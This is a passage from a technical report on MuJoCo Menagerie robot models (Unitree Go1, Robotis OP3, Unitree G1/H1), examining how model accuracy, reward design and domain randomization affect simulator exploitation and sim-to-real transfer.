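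The scale combines stability, which is the main difference between C and B, with whether the values are believable, which separates B from A. A model whose motor is twice as strong as the real robot's can be stable and earn a B, and a policy could learn a jump with it that the real robot cannot make. The grade also does not identify which values are unrealistic. For a walking task, a wrong camera position is harmless, but a wrong torque limit at the knee could determine which gait the policy learns.

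In the contributing guide, Google DeepMind (2025) describes automatic tests that look for instabilities in the simulation. Tests of realism, such as whether a simulated trajectory matches a recorded one, were still only planned. A model can therefore pass the tests and still allow exploits that don't make the simulation unstable.

By 30 May 2025, the README's list of humanoids gave each robot's maker and license but no longer its grade, as the changes in *Add MJX variant of g1.xml* (2025) show. The 2024 grades are still useful as a record of what the maintainers thought of their models at the time. Some files have changed since then, so a B from 2024 is not a grade of the current Go1 or G1 model.

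### Corrections since the launch

Several dated corrections show what kinds of faults the rules don't prevent. The index Ecosyste.ms' *google-deepmind/mujoco_menagerie issues and pull requests* includes a report from around June 2024 that the Lite 6, an arm made by UFactory, would not load because of its joint limits. The contributor eufrizz proposed turning on a setting called autolimits, which makes MuJoCo enforce every range in the file. This fault was harmless to training because nobody can train a policy on a robot that doesn't load. A file that loaded but ignored the limits would have been dangerous, because the arm could have rotated its elbow past the mechanical stop to reach a target by a shorter route.

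Around August 2024, the user jc-bao reported a collision problem in a link at the base of Spot's arm. If a collision shape is missing there, a policy can fold the arm through the robot's back and save time on every reach. An oversized shape blocks postures the real arm can take, and it may press against a neighboring part, producing a force that a policy can use to push off.

Menagerie's model of the Apptronik Apollo humanoid needed several corrections in the four months after its release on 20 December 2024. On 15 March 2025, the maintainers fixed the orientation of the outer finger segments. Before that, a policy could have learned a grip that relied on the fingertips pointing the wrong way.

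They also corrected the position of Apollo's inertial sensor twice, in January and again in April, the second time at Apptronik's request. This fault differs from the others because moving a sensor does not change how the body moves, but it does change what the accelerometer measures when the torso turns. If the sensor is 10 cm too far from the axis and the torso rotates at 3 radians per second, the reading is off by 0.9 m/s². A policy that relied on this reading might stumble on the real robot even if it had never exploited the simulator.

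On 30 May 2025, the maintainers added a version of the G1 for MJX, the form of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. It has hand-designed collision shapes and PD gains that *Add MJX variant of g1.xml* describes as "lower, more realistic". The standard version's position actuators need tuning, according to its README. Gains that are too high let a simulated joint follow its target more closely than the real joint can, so a policy can learn foot placements that depend on this precision.

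These corrections also suggest how long a model error can last. Apollo's fingertips were wrong for almost three months, even though Menagerie has strict rules about sources, and a policy trained on the model in that period would have learned with the wrong fingertips. If a paper names only "the Menagerie Apollo", without a version, readers can't tell which hand the experiment used.

### Realistic and calibrated models

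Zakka does not claim that a Menagerie model exactly matches a particular laboratory's robot. The masses describe the design, so they leave out wear, replacement parts and differences between units. Joint friction, actuator dynamics and sensor delays also depend on the individual machine, so a shared file can't supply their exact values.

A model can therefore be realistic without being calibrated. A realistic model has values that are all believable for that type of robot. Calibrating it means recording how a real robot moves, then adjusting the values until the simulation matches the recording. According to the grades of May 2024, 29 of the 30 models had not been properly calibrated.

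Later, in April 2025, quagla (2025), a member of the Google DeepMind team, contributed parameters identified from measurements under torque control. This method commands torque directly, so a position servo's gains don't affect the estimates of joint friction and inertia. MuJoCo now includes a toolbox for this kind of fitting. However, even a calibrated file describes the particular robot that was measured, and another from the same factory may have stiffer joints.

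Like MuJoCo's zero defaults, the missing details tend to make the task easier for the policy. Without a delay, a policy can react to a stumble the moment it begins. On hardware with a 20-millisecond delay, a joint turning at 10 radians per second moves another 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, before the correction starts. A policy that relies on very fast corrections to balance can therefore perform very well in simulation but fall over on the robot.

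MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists a new actuator for direct-current motors in version 3.7.0, released on 14 April. The actuator can represent inductance (which delays the current), cogging (small jerks from the motor's magnets) and changes in electrical resistance as the motor heats up. A Menagerie model benefits only if somebody enters the values for its motors, and getting accurate values again requires measurements.

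An uncalibrated model can still prevent many exploits if its errors are small. If a CAD mass is 5 percent too low, domain randomization that varies the mass by 10 percent in each direction will include the true value, so the policy has to work at that mass too. The same range applied to motor strength would not include the true value if the modelled motor were ten times too strong.

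## Unitree Go1: a real quadruped model under two kinds of reward

The Unitree Go1 is a commercial robot dog. Each leg has three motors, which swing the leg sideways, swing the thigh forward and back, and bend the knee. Researchers have trained policies for the Go1 with the reward from Gym's Ant environment and also with rewards designed for the physical robot. We can therefore compare the Go1 with the Ant under the same reward, and then see what changes when the Go1 is trained with a different one.

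### The Go1 in numbers

The documentation of MotrixSim, a physics simulator, includes an MJCF file for the Go1. The file contains settings for MJX, so it was probably adapted for training and is not Menagerie's standard file. Its time step is 4 milliseconds, compared with 2 in the standard file, and other values may also differ.

| Property | Value in the file |
| --- | --- |
| Mass | 12.74 kg in total: 5.20 kg for the trunk and 1.88 kg for each leg |
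| Torque limit at both hip joints | 23.7 N·m |
| Torque limit at the knee | 35.55 N·m |
| Armature | 0.005 kg·m² |
| Joint damping | 0.5 N·m·s/rad |
| Friction loss | 0.3 N·m at the hip joints, 1.0 N·m at the knee |
| Position gain (kp) | 35 N·m/rad |
| Foot shape | sphere with a radius of 2.3 cm |
| Foot contact | priority 10, default friction of 1, impedance rising from 0.9 to 0.99 over the first millimetre of overlap |

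The Go1's torque limits are 1.9 N·m per kilogram of the robot's mass at the hip and 2.8 at the knee. Walker2d's limit is 4.2. The Ant's is 165 if its gear is 150, as assumed earlier, which would make its motors 59 times as strong for its mass as the Go1's knee motors.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the Ant's legs are longer. Full knee torque produces 167 newtons of force at the end of the Go1's 21.3 cm shin, or 1.3 times the robot's weight. The same calculation for the Ant gave 34 times its weight. No single motor can throw the Go1 into the air, but the robot can still jump if several legs push together.

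The armature is also much smaller relative to the limb's inertia than the value assumed for the Ant. The shin has an inertia of about 0.0057 kg·m² around the knee, so an armature of 0.005 nearly doubles it. If the rest of the robot stays still and the shin swings freely, full torque accelerates it at about 3,200 rad/s², compared with 6,100 without armature. This is a higher acceleration than that of the Walker2d's foot, so light parts can still move very quickly in a realistic model.

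Some of that quickness may come from a model error. The file applies the same torque limit at every speed, while a real motor has less torque available when it spins fast. Joint damping partly compensates by removing 15 N·m at 30 radians per second. In 2024, the Go1 model had a grade of B in Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo Menagerie*, which allows for errors of this kind.

Every joint in the file has a soft position servo. A gap of 0.1 radian between the target and actual angles produces only 3.5 N·m of torque. To get full torque, a policy has to set a target about 39 degrees from the current angle at the hip, or 58 degrees at the knee.

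When two shapes touch, the one with the higher priority sets the friction. The Go1's feet have a priority of 10, so making the floor slippery changes nothing under them unless the floor's priority is above 10. A researcher who missed this could believe that a policy had trained on a slippery floor when the friction coefficient under the feet had always been 1.

### The Go1 in the Ant task

The Farama Foundation's tutorial *Load custom quadruped robot environments* puts the Menagerie Go1 into version 5 of the Ant task. It comes closest to changing only the robot's body, because most of the reward stays the same. The survival bonus of 1 point per step, the forward reward and the contact cost keep their weights. The Go1 has 13 moving bodies, as the Ant does, so the contact cost still cannot exceed 0.039 per step. A robot that stamps its feet hard enough to incur the full penalty can make up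 for it by moving 4 centimetres per second faster.

The tutorial does change several other settings:

- The permitted trunk height becomes 0.195 to 0.75 metres, instead of 0.2 to 1.0.
- The weight of the control cost drops from 0.5 to 0.05.
- The policy acts once every 25 simulation steps instead of every 5, because the Go1 file's steps are shorter. The rate stays at 20 decisions per second.

Farama attributes the lower control-cost weight to the Go1's stronger motors, but the type of command may matter more. If the standard file uses position servos, as the MotrixSim copy does, an action is a target angle in radians, and the control cost penalizes large angles instead of large torques. The knee's range runs from −2.818 to −0.888 radians, so the square of each knee command is at least 0.79 even when the robot stands still. With the Ant's original control-cost weight, the penalty for the four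 knees alone would be at least 1.58 points per step, more than the survival bonus. A robot standing still would lose points at every step and could stop the loss by falling over. With the new weight, the minimum penalty would be 0.16, so the robot could gain points by standing.

Switching to the new body thus introduced a reward error, which the tutorial's settings largely remove. Even with the lower weight, the cost penalizes targets far from zero rather than effort, since the torque depends on how far the joint is from its target.

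The only result in the tutorial is a video of the trained robot, which reaches up to 4.7 metres per second, the same top speed the manufacturer gives. The match is mildly encouraging, because a model with motors like the Ant's could probably have gone much faster. However, this is a peak speed in simulation, and Farama reports neither the gait nor a test on a real Go1. At that speed, the robot travels 23.5 centimetres between decisions.

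The height rule stops the Go1 from sliding on its back, since its trunk would then be only about 6 centimetres off the ground, but it doesn't stop the robot from walking upside down. The thigh joint turns from −0.686 to 4.501 radians, which includes the position where the leg points straight up from the trunk. With its knees as straight as they go, an inverted Go1 could hold its trunk up to 38 centimetres above the floor, well inside the permitted range, and earn the same reward as an upright one at the same speed and cost. The real joint limits allow this behavior, though nobody seems to have reported it.

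Farama mostly advises adjusting the task to the robot. The tutorial recommends ending the episode when the robot falls or jumps very high, and revising the settings if training shows that some were wrong. In the announcement of version 5, Farama Foundation developers suggest starting with a control cost of zero and raising it as needed. They give the ANYmal B, another real quadruped, a control cost weight of 0.001 and a narrower height range. The two realistic robots in these examples therefore have different rewards, and no published test appears to have replaced the Ant with a real quadruped while keeping everything else the same.

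### A reward for following commands

MuJoCo Playground is a library of training tasks that uses Menagerie's robots. Its Go1 tasks include following a joystick, getting up after a fall, and balancing on the front or hind legs. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, built the joystick task around a command with three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The main term of the reward is

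r = k exp(−‖v_command − v‖² / σ)

where v is the robot's actual horizontal velocity, k is the largest reward available and σ sets how much error the formula tolerates. A second term of the same form covers the turning rate.

Unlike the Ant's reward, this one falls when the robot exceeds the commanded speed. For example, if σ = 0.25 and the command is 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second earns all of k, one moving at 1.5 earns 37 percent of it, and one moving at 4.7 earns practically nothing. The fastest Go1 in Farama's video would score close to the maximum in the Ant task but close to zero here. Once a policy can follow the command, using a simulator fault to go faster doesn't increase its reward.

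The actions are target angles around a default pose:

q_target = q_default + k_a a

The factor k_a scales the policy's output a, and a PD controller turns the target into a torque. An output of zero sets the target to the default stance, so an untrained policy starts close to standing. For the other tasks, the new target is the previous target plus k_a a. If the outputs are bounded, this limits how far the policy can move the target in each step.

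Playground adds many smaller terms to the tracking reward. The following ones bear most directly on exploits.

| Penalized quantity | Movement that becomes expensive |
| --- | --- |
| Squared change in the action since the last step | rapid switching between commands |
| Squared joint torque | pushing hard |
| Torque times joint speed | pushing hard and fast |
| Squared horizontal speed of a foot on the ground | skating |
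| Squared vertical speed of the trunk | hopping |
| Squared rolling and pitching rate | rocking |
| Squared tilt of the trunk | leaning or tipping over |
| Distance from the desired foot height, weighted by foot speed | dragging the feet |

Only one or two of these terms have even a weak counterpart in the Ant's reward. None of the terms comes from the Go1's hardware, and a designer could apply the whole list to an invented quadruped. Zakka and colleagues describe reward design as iterative, because reinforcement learning is good at finding policies that collect reward but often behave unexpectedly. They trained on models of real robots, so they evidently still had to iterate on the reward even with realistic bodies.

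The total is a weighted sum of all the terms, which Playground clips so that it never falls below zero. Without clipping, a policy at the start of training whose penalties outweighed its tracking reward would lose points at every step and could improve its return by ending the episode early.

Clipping also limits the penalty for violent movement. Suppose a normal step earns 0.8 points and a violent correction has a raw score of −10. Ten steps that include one such correction would total −2.8 points without clipping but 7.2 with it. A policy can therefore make an occasional violent movement and lose no more than one step's reward. The penalty for ending an episode is limited in the same way because it is part of the clipped sum, so the loss of all later rewards is the main deterrent to falling.

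Zakka and colleagues also randomize the simulation in Playground, adding noise to all sensor readings and varying ground friction, payload mass, the links' centers of mass, the armature and the joints' calibration offsets. Their examples don't include motor strength, so if the file's torque limits were too high, this randomization would not expose the error. The penalties on torque and energy would still discourage heavy use of the motors.

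Training on flat ground, with forward commands of up to 1.5 metres per second, took about five minutes on two graphics cards. Zakka and colleagues then widened the range of turning rates and continued training on uneven ground.

All four Go1 policies (joystick, getting up, and the two balancing tasks) ran on the real robot without further training. They coped with uneven ground and moderate pushes, and in one recording the robot recovers from a kick while moving at about 2 metres per second. Zakka and colleagues tested on grass, concrete and indoor floors, and describe the transfer as robust. They count trials for their hand and arm tasks but give no number of attempts, falls or successes for the Go1, so readers can't tell how often these policies fail on hardware.

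### A limit on power

A torque limit restricts how hard a joint can push but not how fast it can move while pushing that hard. Nothing in the MotrixSim file prevents all four knees from extending at full torque and 20 radians per second, which would take about 2,800 watts of mechanical power. A robot lying on its back could use such a burst to flip itself over.

Playground ends an episode of the getting-up task if the robot's power exceeds 400 watts. One knee at full torque reaches this limit at 11 radians per second, while all twelve motors at full torque reach it at an average of only 1.2 radians per second. The robot can still push hard while moving slowly, or move its legs quickly with little torque, but it can't combine high torque and high speed in many joints at once. A second round of training adds a penalty on joint velocity.

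For the handstand and the footstand (its counterpart on the hind legs), Zakka and colleagues gradually reduce the power limit from 400 to 200 watts, with added penalties on energy and joint acceleration. This resembles the advice of Reda and colleagues to start with high torque limits and lower them later.

With a penalty, a violent movement is still worthwhile if it earns more reward than the penalty subtracts, whereas a cutoff takes away all the remaining reward in the episode. Clipping the total doesn't limit this loss, which covers all future steps and is far larger than a single step's reward.

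Playground sets the power limit in the task and uses different values for the same robot, so the limit isn't a measured property of the Go1. It could still count as part of the robot's body, since a real battery and real motors also have power limits. Zakka and colleagues report no run without the limit, so it is unclear whether policies would have thrown the robot upright in simulation or whether the limit was only a precaution for the hardware.

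### When only the feet can touch

The joystick task is less faithful than the robot file in one important way, because only the feet collide. The trunk, thighs and shins pass through the floor and one another.

The reason is speed, because MJX spends time on every contact that could occur, whether or not it does. The MotrixSim file has 31 collision shapes, so there are 31 possible contacts with the floor, plus any between parts of the robot, compared with four if only the feet can collide. The README of *bitbots wolfgang rl walk*, a project that trains a humanoid, recommends the same simplification for the same reason. On one A100 graphics card, Playground's joystick task on flat ground ran at about 417,000 steps per second, while the getting-up task, which uses the full set of collision shapes, ran at 96,000. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the collision shapes may not explain the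 whole factor of four.

The missing shapes allow several exploits. A leg could swing through its neighbor, saving the time a real leg would need to go around. A robot could crouch until its shins sank into the floor, or recover from a stumble by letting its trunk dip below the floor.

The robot could also hang below the floor from its feet. Its trunk can pass through the floor, its joint ranges let the legs point upward, and the floor would still hold up the feet. Hanging is stable, like a pendulum, so the robot would hardly need to balance.

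Playground ends the episode if the robot turns upside down, so a policy can't keep running with the robot on its back, where the missing trunk contact would let the body sink into the ground. This rule would not end the episode for the hanging robot, whose trunk stays upright, but other parts of the task make that posture unlikely. One reward term favors joint angles near the default pose, and the action formula also places the targets around that pose. With a small k_a, the policy could not command the legs to point upward.

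None of these exploits has been reported. The transfer to hardware is fairly good evidence that the final joystick policies did not depend on them, because the real Go1's shins and trunk do hit things, and a gait that needed one leg to pass through another would have failed at once. Playground thus produced usable walking with a deliberately less realistic body, while the reward and the action formula discouraged much of what the missing shapes allowed.

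### Rewards written by a language model

The Playground results show one reward that works, but no failed reward to compare it with. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) provide failed alternatives in *DrEureka*. They trained a simulated Go1 in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator to run forward at 2 metres per second, using reward functions written by the language model GPT-4. They then tested the policies on a real Go1 on a 5-metre track.

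They started from an earlier method called Eureka, which gives GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task. GPT-4 writes several reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one, measures how well each policy does the task in simulation, and returns the scores to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. After several rounds, Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.

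Choosing rewards on simulated performance alone risks the simulation optimization bias described earlier. Ma and colleagues point out that straining the motors or moving unnaturally can often raise the simulated score, so the search tends to favor rewards without safety terms. DrEureka therefore adds a request for stable and smooth movement to the prompt. GPT-4 chooses how to write the safety terms and weigh them against speed.

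To prepare the domain randomization, Ma and colleagues run the trained policy in simulations with one physical parameter changed at a time and note the range of values at which it still succeeds. For motor strength, this range went from half the default to double. Since the policy still worked at half strength, it evidently did not depend on excess torque. They then give the ranges to GPT-4, which proposes 16 sets of randomization settings, and train a new policy with each set.

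The real-world results, averaged over three training runs per setting, were as follows.

| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka, without the safety instruction | none | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka, with the safety instruction | none | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice, best set | 1.83 | 5.00 |
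| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice without the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Human-designed | human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison for this question because they use the same robot and simulator, both without randomization, and differ only in the reward. The real robot did not move forward at all with the reward from plain Eureka, but it moved forward over 4 metres on average with the reward that GPT-4 wrote with the safety instruction.

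The two rewards may differ in more than their safety terms, because GPT-4 wrote them in separate searches. A speed of zero on hardware doesn't prove that the policy exploited the simulator. Ma and colleagues conclude only that a reward design method suited to simulation is not enough for transfer. Overstrained motors are a plausible explanation for the zero speed, because they designed their method to prevent overstrain, but this result doesn't include a count of unnatural gaits in simulation.

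The fifth row shows that policies trained with a careful reward can also fail. Without the tested ranges, GPT-4 had to guess how widely to vary the physics. Fifteen of the 16 resulting policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often so violently that the motors' protection cut the power, and Ma and colleagues counted those runs as zero. These policies were trained with the same safety-conscious reward as the ones that ran well.

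A milder version of the problem occurred when Ma and colleagues randomized over the full tested ranges, including friction coefficients from 0 to 10. The robot still ran at 1.43 metres per second, but it used more hip torque than it needed. Randomization can therefore encourage violent movement as well as prevent it, because a policy that must handle extreme conditions may learn to use extra force in all conditions.

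Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance on an inflated yoga ball. Isaac Gym could not accurately model a soft, bouncy ball, so the simulation had a known error. The real robot still stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, attached by a strap to a person who could support it if it fell. In simulation, where random disturbances made the task harder, the average was 10.7 seconds. A policy can thus transfer despite a substantial modeling error if its training doesn't allow it to rely on the erroneous detail.

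### How much the body explains

Every policy in DrEureka's experiment used the same Go1 model, yet real-world speed ranged from 0 to 1.83 metres per second, depending on the reward and the randomization. A realistic body is therefore not enough to produce a usable gait. Farama's example is consistent with this, because the Go1's joints allow it to walk upside down and the Ant's reward has no term against doing so.

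It is harder to judge whether a realistic body is necessary, because both successful projects started from a model of the actual robot and neither trained a version with false masses or motors ten times too strong. The Go1's torque limits do prevent the Ant's most obvious impossibility, a single motor throwing the whole robot into the air. A penalty is less reliable, because training can still favor a movement whose reward exceeds the penalty. The realistic body probably helps mainly by limiting what the robot can do. Within those limits, the reward and the randomization had the larger measured effect on whether the Go1 walked.

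The missing experiment would train an invented quadruped with Playground's reward. If an Ant given a speed command, the same penalties and a power cutoff learned to walk calmly, then the reward would mostly explain the Go1's calm walk. The Go1's real torque limits would be the main explanation if the Ant still launched itself. The experiment could only be run in simulation because there is no real Ant, and the experimenters would have to inspect and count the movements themselves.

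## Robotis OP3: the humanoid whose parameters were measured

The Robotis OP3 is the best test of how much an accurate model reduces simulator exploitation. It was the only robot Google DeepMind graded A+ in 2024, because its parameter values came from proper system identification. If accurate parameters prevent exploits, policies trained on the OP3 model should rarely exploit the simulator.

The OP3 is a small, low-cost humanoid, 51 cm tall and 3.5 kg according to its manufacturer, ROBOTIS. Its 20 joints all use the same type of servo, a unit that combines a motor, gears, an angle sensor and a controller. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained simulated OP3s in MuJoCo to play one-against-one soccer, then tested the learned skills on real robots. The paper doesn't mention Menagerie, so the library's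 model file may differ from the one they used, although both come from Google DeepMind.

### Fitting the servo to a recording

To identify the servo, Haarnoja and colleagues attached a known load to one motor, sent it a sinusoidal command at varying frequencies, and recorded the joint's angle. They then simulated the same test and adjusted the simulated servo until its angle matched the recording. In simplified form, the joint obeys

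(I + A) q̈ = τ − d q̇ − friction − load torque

τ = kp (u − q), limited to ±τ_max

where I is the inertia of the load, A the armature, d the damping and u the commanded angle. Armature matters most when the joint changes speed quickly, and damping when it moves fast, so a range of frequencies helps to separate the two.

The known load is needed to fix the scale of the parameters. An unloaded joint would follow the same path if its gain, torque limit, damping, friction and armature were all doubled, so angle recordings would be the same for a weak motor with a light rotor and a strong motor with a heavy one.

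The fit gave these values:

| Parameter | Value | What it means for the OP3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torque limit | 4.1 N·m | enough to hold up the robot's weight 12 cm from the joint |
| Position gain (kp) | 21.1 N·m/rad | full torque when the joint is 11 degrees from its target |
| Armature | 0.045 kg·m² | as much inertia as a 1 kg weight 21 cm from the joint |
| Damping | 1.084 N·m·s/rad | cancels full torque at about 3.8 rad/s |
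| Friction loss | 0.03 N·m | less than 1 percent of full torque |

The OP3's armature is nine times the Go1's, though the OP3 is a much smaller robot. If its shin and foot have an inertia of 0.005 kg·m² around the knee, full torque from rest would accelerate them at 820 rad/s² without armature and 82 rad/s² with it. A modeler who left the armature at MuJoCo's default of zero would give the policy a leg that accelerates ten times as fast as the real one.

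A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so it loses torque at high speed. The OP3's damping value also approximates this loss, which the Go1 file largely omits. The damping limits an unloaded OP3 joint to about 3.8 radians per second, while damping and friction in the Go1 file don't cancel the knee's full torque until 69 radians per second.

This test is cheaper than measuring torque directly. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a paper on fitting motor models, notes that torque measurements usually need external sensors or test stands, which add cost and are prone to noise and calibration errors. The builders of ToddlerBot, another small humanoid, also use a weighted arm to estimate the parameters of Dynamixel servos. Their guide, *System Identification*, uses battery cells as adjustable weights.

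### What the five parameters leave out

The simulated servo delivers exactly the torque that the position controller commands, up to its limit. The real servo controls the voltage at the motor's coils, so its torque also depends on the battery. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the robot's behavior was very sensitive to the battery's charge level, which limited operation to 5 to 10 minutes per charge. A three-cell lithium battery falls from about 12.6 volts when full to about 10.5 when nearly empty, which would reduce a stalled motor's torque by about a sixth.

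Friction also varies with a joint's motion and load. According to the documentation of BAM (Better Actuator Models), a library of servo models, its extended friction models include the Stribeck effect, in which friction falls as a joint starts to move, and friction in the gears that depends on the load they carry. Load-dependent friction helps a real servo hold a heavy limb still but reduces the torque available to lift it, so leaving it out could make a movement too easy or too hard in simulation.

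Position control reduces the effect of errors in the motor model on the motion, because the servo corrects its own angle at a high frequency. Policies that commanded positions transferred to the real robot, but when Haarnoja and colleagues commanded the motor's current directly, the difference between simulation and reality was too large for transfer. The A+ grade therefore doesn't guarantee transfer with every kind of command.

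### Training the soccer player

The simulated pitch measures 5 by 4 metres. The policy acts 40 times per second and outputs 20 target angles, which Haarnoja and colleagues restrict to a narrower range than the joints allow, to reduce collisions between the robot's own limbs. They then smooth each target:

u_t = 0.8 u_{t−1} + 0.2 a_t

Here a_t is the policy's output and u_t is the target sent to the servo. If the output jumps to a new angle and stays there, the target moves a fifth of the way in the first step and two thirds of the way after five steps, or 125 milliseconds. The filter makes rapid shaking ineffective, and it would do the same for an invented robot.

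Training had two stages. In the first, one policy learned to get up, guided by poses from a scripted routine, and another learned to score against an opponent that could barely stand. In the second, a single policy learned from both and then played against earlier copies of itself. The three training runs simulated 912 days of movement in 240 hours, which gave the optimizer many chances to find faults in the model.

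### Results on the real robot

Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the OP3's scripted walk and turn on a real robot, then compared the final policy with the scripted movements available for the OP3. Each hardware measurement used ten successful episodes, except the scoring test, which used 50.

| Test | Scripted, real | Learned, real | Learned, simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
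| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed from a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |
| Get up and score within 10 seconds | not tested | 29 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The differences between the last two columns are small compared with the policy's advantage over the scripts in walking, turning and getting up. The real robot walked faster than the simulated one, so the fast walk evidently didn't depend on the simulated motor being too strong. The real robot took 0.2 seconds longer to get up, which could be due to the simulated motor being slightly too strong, though there could be other causes.

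The scoring gap is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so it could be due to chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball in all 50 attempts.

The learned policy fell in 3 of its 13 turning trials, and Haarnoja and colleagues left those trials out of the average speed. The scripted turn stayed upright ten times in a row. To turn, the learned policy pivots on one corner of a foot. The real robot does this too, so a movement that could look like an exploit of the contact solver in a simulation video isn't necessarily one.

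A less accurate model of the OP3 allows an indirect comparison. Bestmann and Zhang optimized a hand-designed walking controller on an OP3 model from RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, and reported 0.45 metres per second in simulation. They acknowledged that the model's motors were unrealistically powerful. The learned policy walked faster on the real robot's weaker motors. Because the controllers also differ, this doesn't measure the effect of the motor error, but it shows that stronger motors alone don't guarantee a higher speed.

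### Randomization, pushes and posture

These results come from policies trained with several aids in addition to the identified servo. At the start of each episode, Haarnoja and colleagues randomized:

- the floor's friction coefficient, from 0.5 to 1.0
- the joints' zero angles, by up to 2.9 degrees
- the angle and position of the inertial sensor, by up to 2 degrees and 5 millimetres
- an extra mass on the torso of up to 0.5 kg, or 14 percent of the robot's weight
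- the delay in the observations, from 10 to 50 milliseconds

They also pushed the simulated torso at a random point every 1 to 3 seconds.

Policies trained without the randomization and pushes fell every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score. Measured servo parameters alone were therefore not enough for even a few steps of walking. The falls alone don't prove that these policies exploited the simulator. Haarnoja and colleagues don't report separate results for the randomization and the pushes. They also don't report any policy trained with guessed servo values, so we can't tell how much the measurements helped.

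The forward lean is a more likely exploit. Policies often learned to lean forward while walking, which made the gait faster but often made the real robot fall. Even with measured servo values, the simulation evidently made leaning safer than it was on the real robot. Haarnoja and colleagues responded by adding a reward bonus for an upright torso, given in full up to a tilt of about 11.5 degrees and falling to zero at about twice that angle. The final policy still leans forward, but less riskily. The bonus discouraged the lean but did not correct whatever made it too easy in simulation.

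### Broken gears and the torque limit

Fast gaits and hard kicks stressed the robots' knees when the feet hit the ground or the ball, and gears broke. Haarnoja and colleagues then added another reward term that penalized peaks above 5 N·m in the knee torque MuJoCo calculates from constraint forces. With this penalty and the posture bonus, the policies rarely broke knee gears, though the study gives no count of broken gears before or after.

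The penalty starts above the servo's torque limit of 4.1 N·m, so the motor alone could never trigger it. Constraint forces from an impact are not subject to that limit.

The rotor shows how large the load on a gear can be. Suppose a knee turning at 3.8 radians per second stops within 5 milliseconds when the foot hits the floor. The gears also have to stop the rotor, whose inertia at the joint is 0.045 kg·m². This requires

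0.045 × 3.8 / 0.005 ≈ 34 N·m

or more than eight times the motor's limit. Correct armature makes this load appear in the simulation, but it doesn't make the gear break. The simulated gear survives any torque, and the policy can make the same kick again in the next episode.

MJCF has no parameter for gear strength, so a designer who wants the policy to protect the gears has to add a penalty or end the episode when the load gets too high. Gear damage is therefore better treated as a reward error than as a model error. A kick that breaks a gear may work once on the real robot, so its score doesn't depend on false physics, but the reward leaves out the cost of the repair.

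Wear causes a similar problem over a longer period. The real robots' performance declined quickly, mainly because the hip joints became loose or the angle sensors lost their calibration, so the team had to do regular maintenance. Randomizing the joints' zero angles prepares a policy for a miscalibrated sensor, but none of the randomized quantities represents a loose hip. Motors also heat up during a match and then produce less torque at the same voltage, which a constant limit of 4.1 N·m doesn't account for.

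Haarnoja and colleagues also added bumpers to the robots' torsos, changed the hips to spread the load, and covered the pitch with rubber tiles, which soften falls and increase friction. The original forearms were hook-shaped and sometimes caught on the robot's own cables, so the team replaced them with printed parts based on the convex hull of the originals. MuJoCo would use the same hull for a collision mesh of the arm, so the new forearms removed a possible mismatch between the real robot's shape and its collision geometry in simulation.

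### Rolling to the ball

Haarnoja and colleagues also trained policies without first teaching them to get up and score. When the reward counted only goals scored and conceded, the robot never learned to stand, and instead rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. The error is in the reward, so accurate motor values do not prevent it.

With the full reward, which penalizes time on the ground, the robot learned to get up but then stood still. The reward weights suggest that it did so because walking risked a fall. Walking straight toward the ball at half a metre per second adds 0.075 points per time step from the two speed terms, while being on the ground subtracts 0.5. Each time step on the ground therefore cancels the reward from about seven time steps of walking. A goal adds 1,000 points, but that reward can't affect training until the robot scores. Haarnoja and colleagues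 conclude that learning to get up and play at the same time was too hard, which is why they trained the two skills separately first.

### Use of the OP3 since the study

The study appeared in *Science Robotics* in April 2024. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a policy on the OP3 model and tested it on hardware. Zakka and colleagues tested Playground's policies on robots including the Berkeley Humanoid and the Unitree G1, but not on the OP3. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for learning whole-body movement by imitation, supports transfer to the G1 and the AgiBot X2 Ultra. MuJoCo made identification easier by adding a toolbox for it in February 2026, but researchers seem to be using other humanoids.

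The OP3 is still in use at RoboCup. Blenders FC's *Hardware specification for Robotis OP3* (2026) describes a robot with a different computer and a smaller battery than the manufacturer lists. The robot weighs 3.2 kg instead of 3.5 and walks at 7.14 centimetres per second, about an eighth of the learned policy's speed. The identified servo values might still suit this robot, but its model would need a new mass distribution.

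## Unitree H1 and G1: humanoid models with nominal parameters

Many humanoid studies now use two Unitree robots, the full-size H1 and the smaller G1. Menagerie's models of both had a grade of B in 2024. Most of the models' parameter values are nominal, meaning they come from the manufacturer's design or a modeler's choice rather than from measurements of a moving robot. The H1 and G1 models therefore show how policies behave when a model broadly matches a real robot but has not been calibrated to it.

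### Where the numbers come from

Menagerie's G1 began as an MJCF description published by Unitree. According to the README in *Add MJX variant of g1.xml*, the modelers grouped the common settings and added a standing pose and position actuators. None of these steps used recordings of a real G1. The masses and joint ranges therefore come from Unitree, and the modelers set the position gains themselves. In December 2024, the maintainers replaced the description with a newer one from Unitree, which has 29 joints without the hands.

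The MJX version of the G1 also changes the number of contact solver iterations, which is an engine setting. Too few iterations leave errors in the contact forces. According to the README, the MJX version transferred to hardware in Playground, so its simplified contacts and lower gains didn't prevent a usable result.

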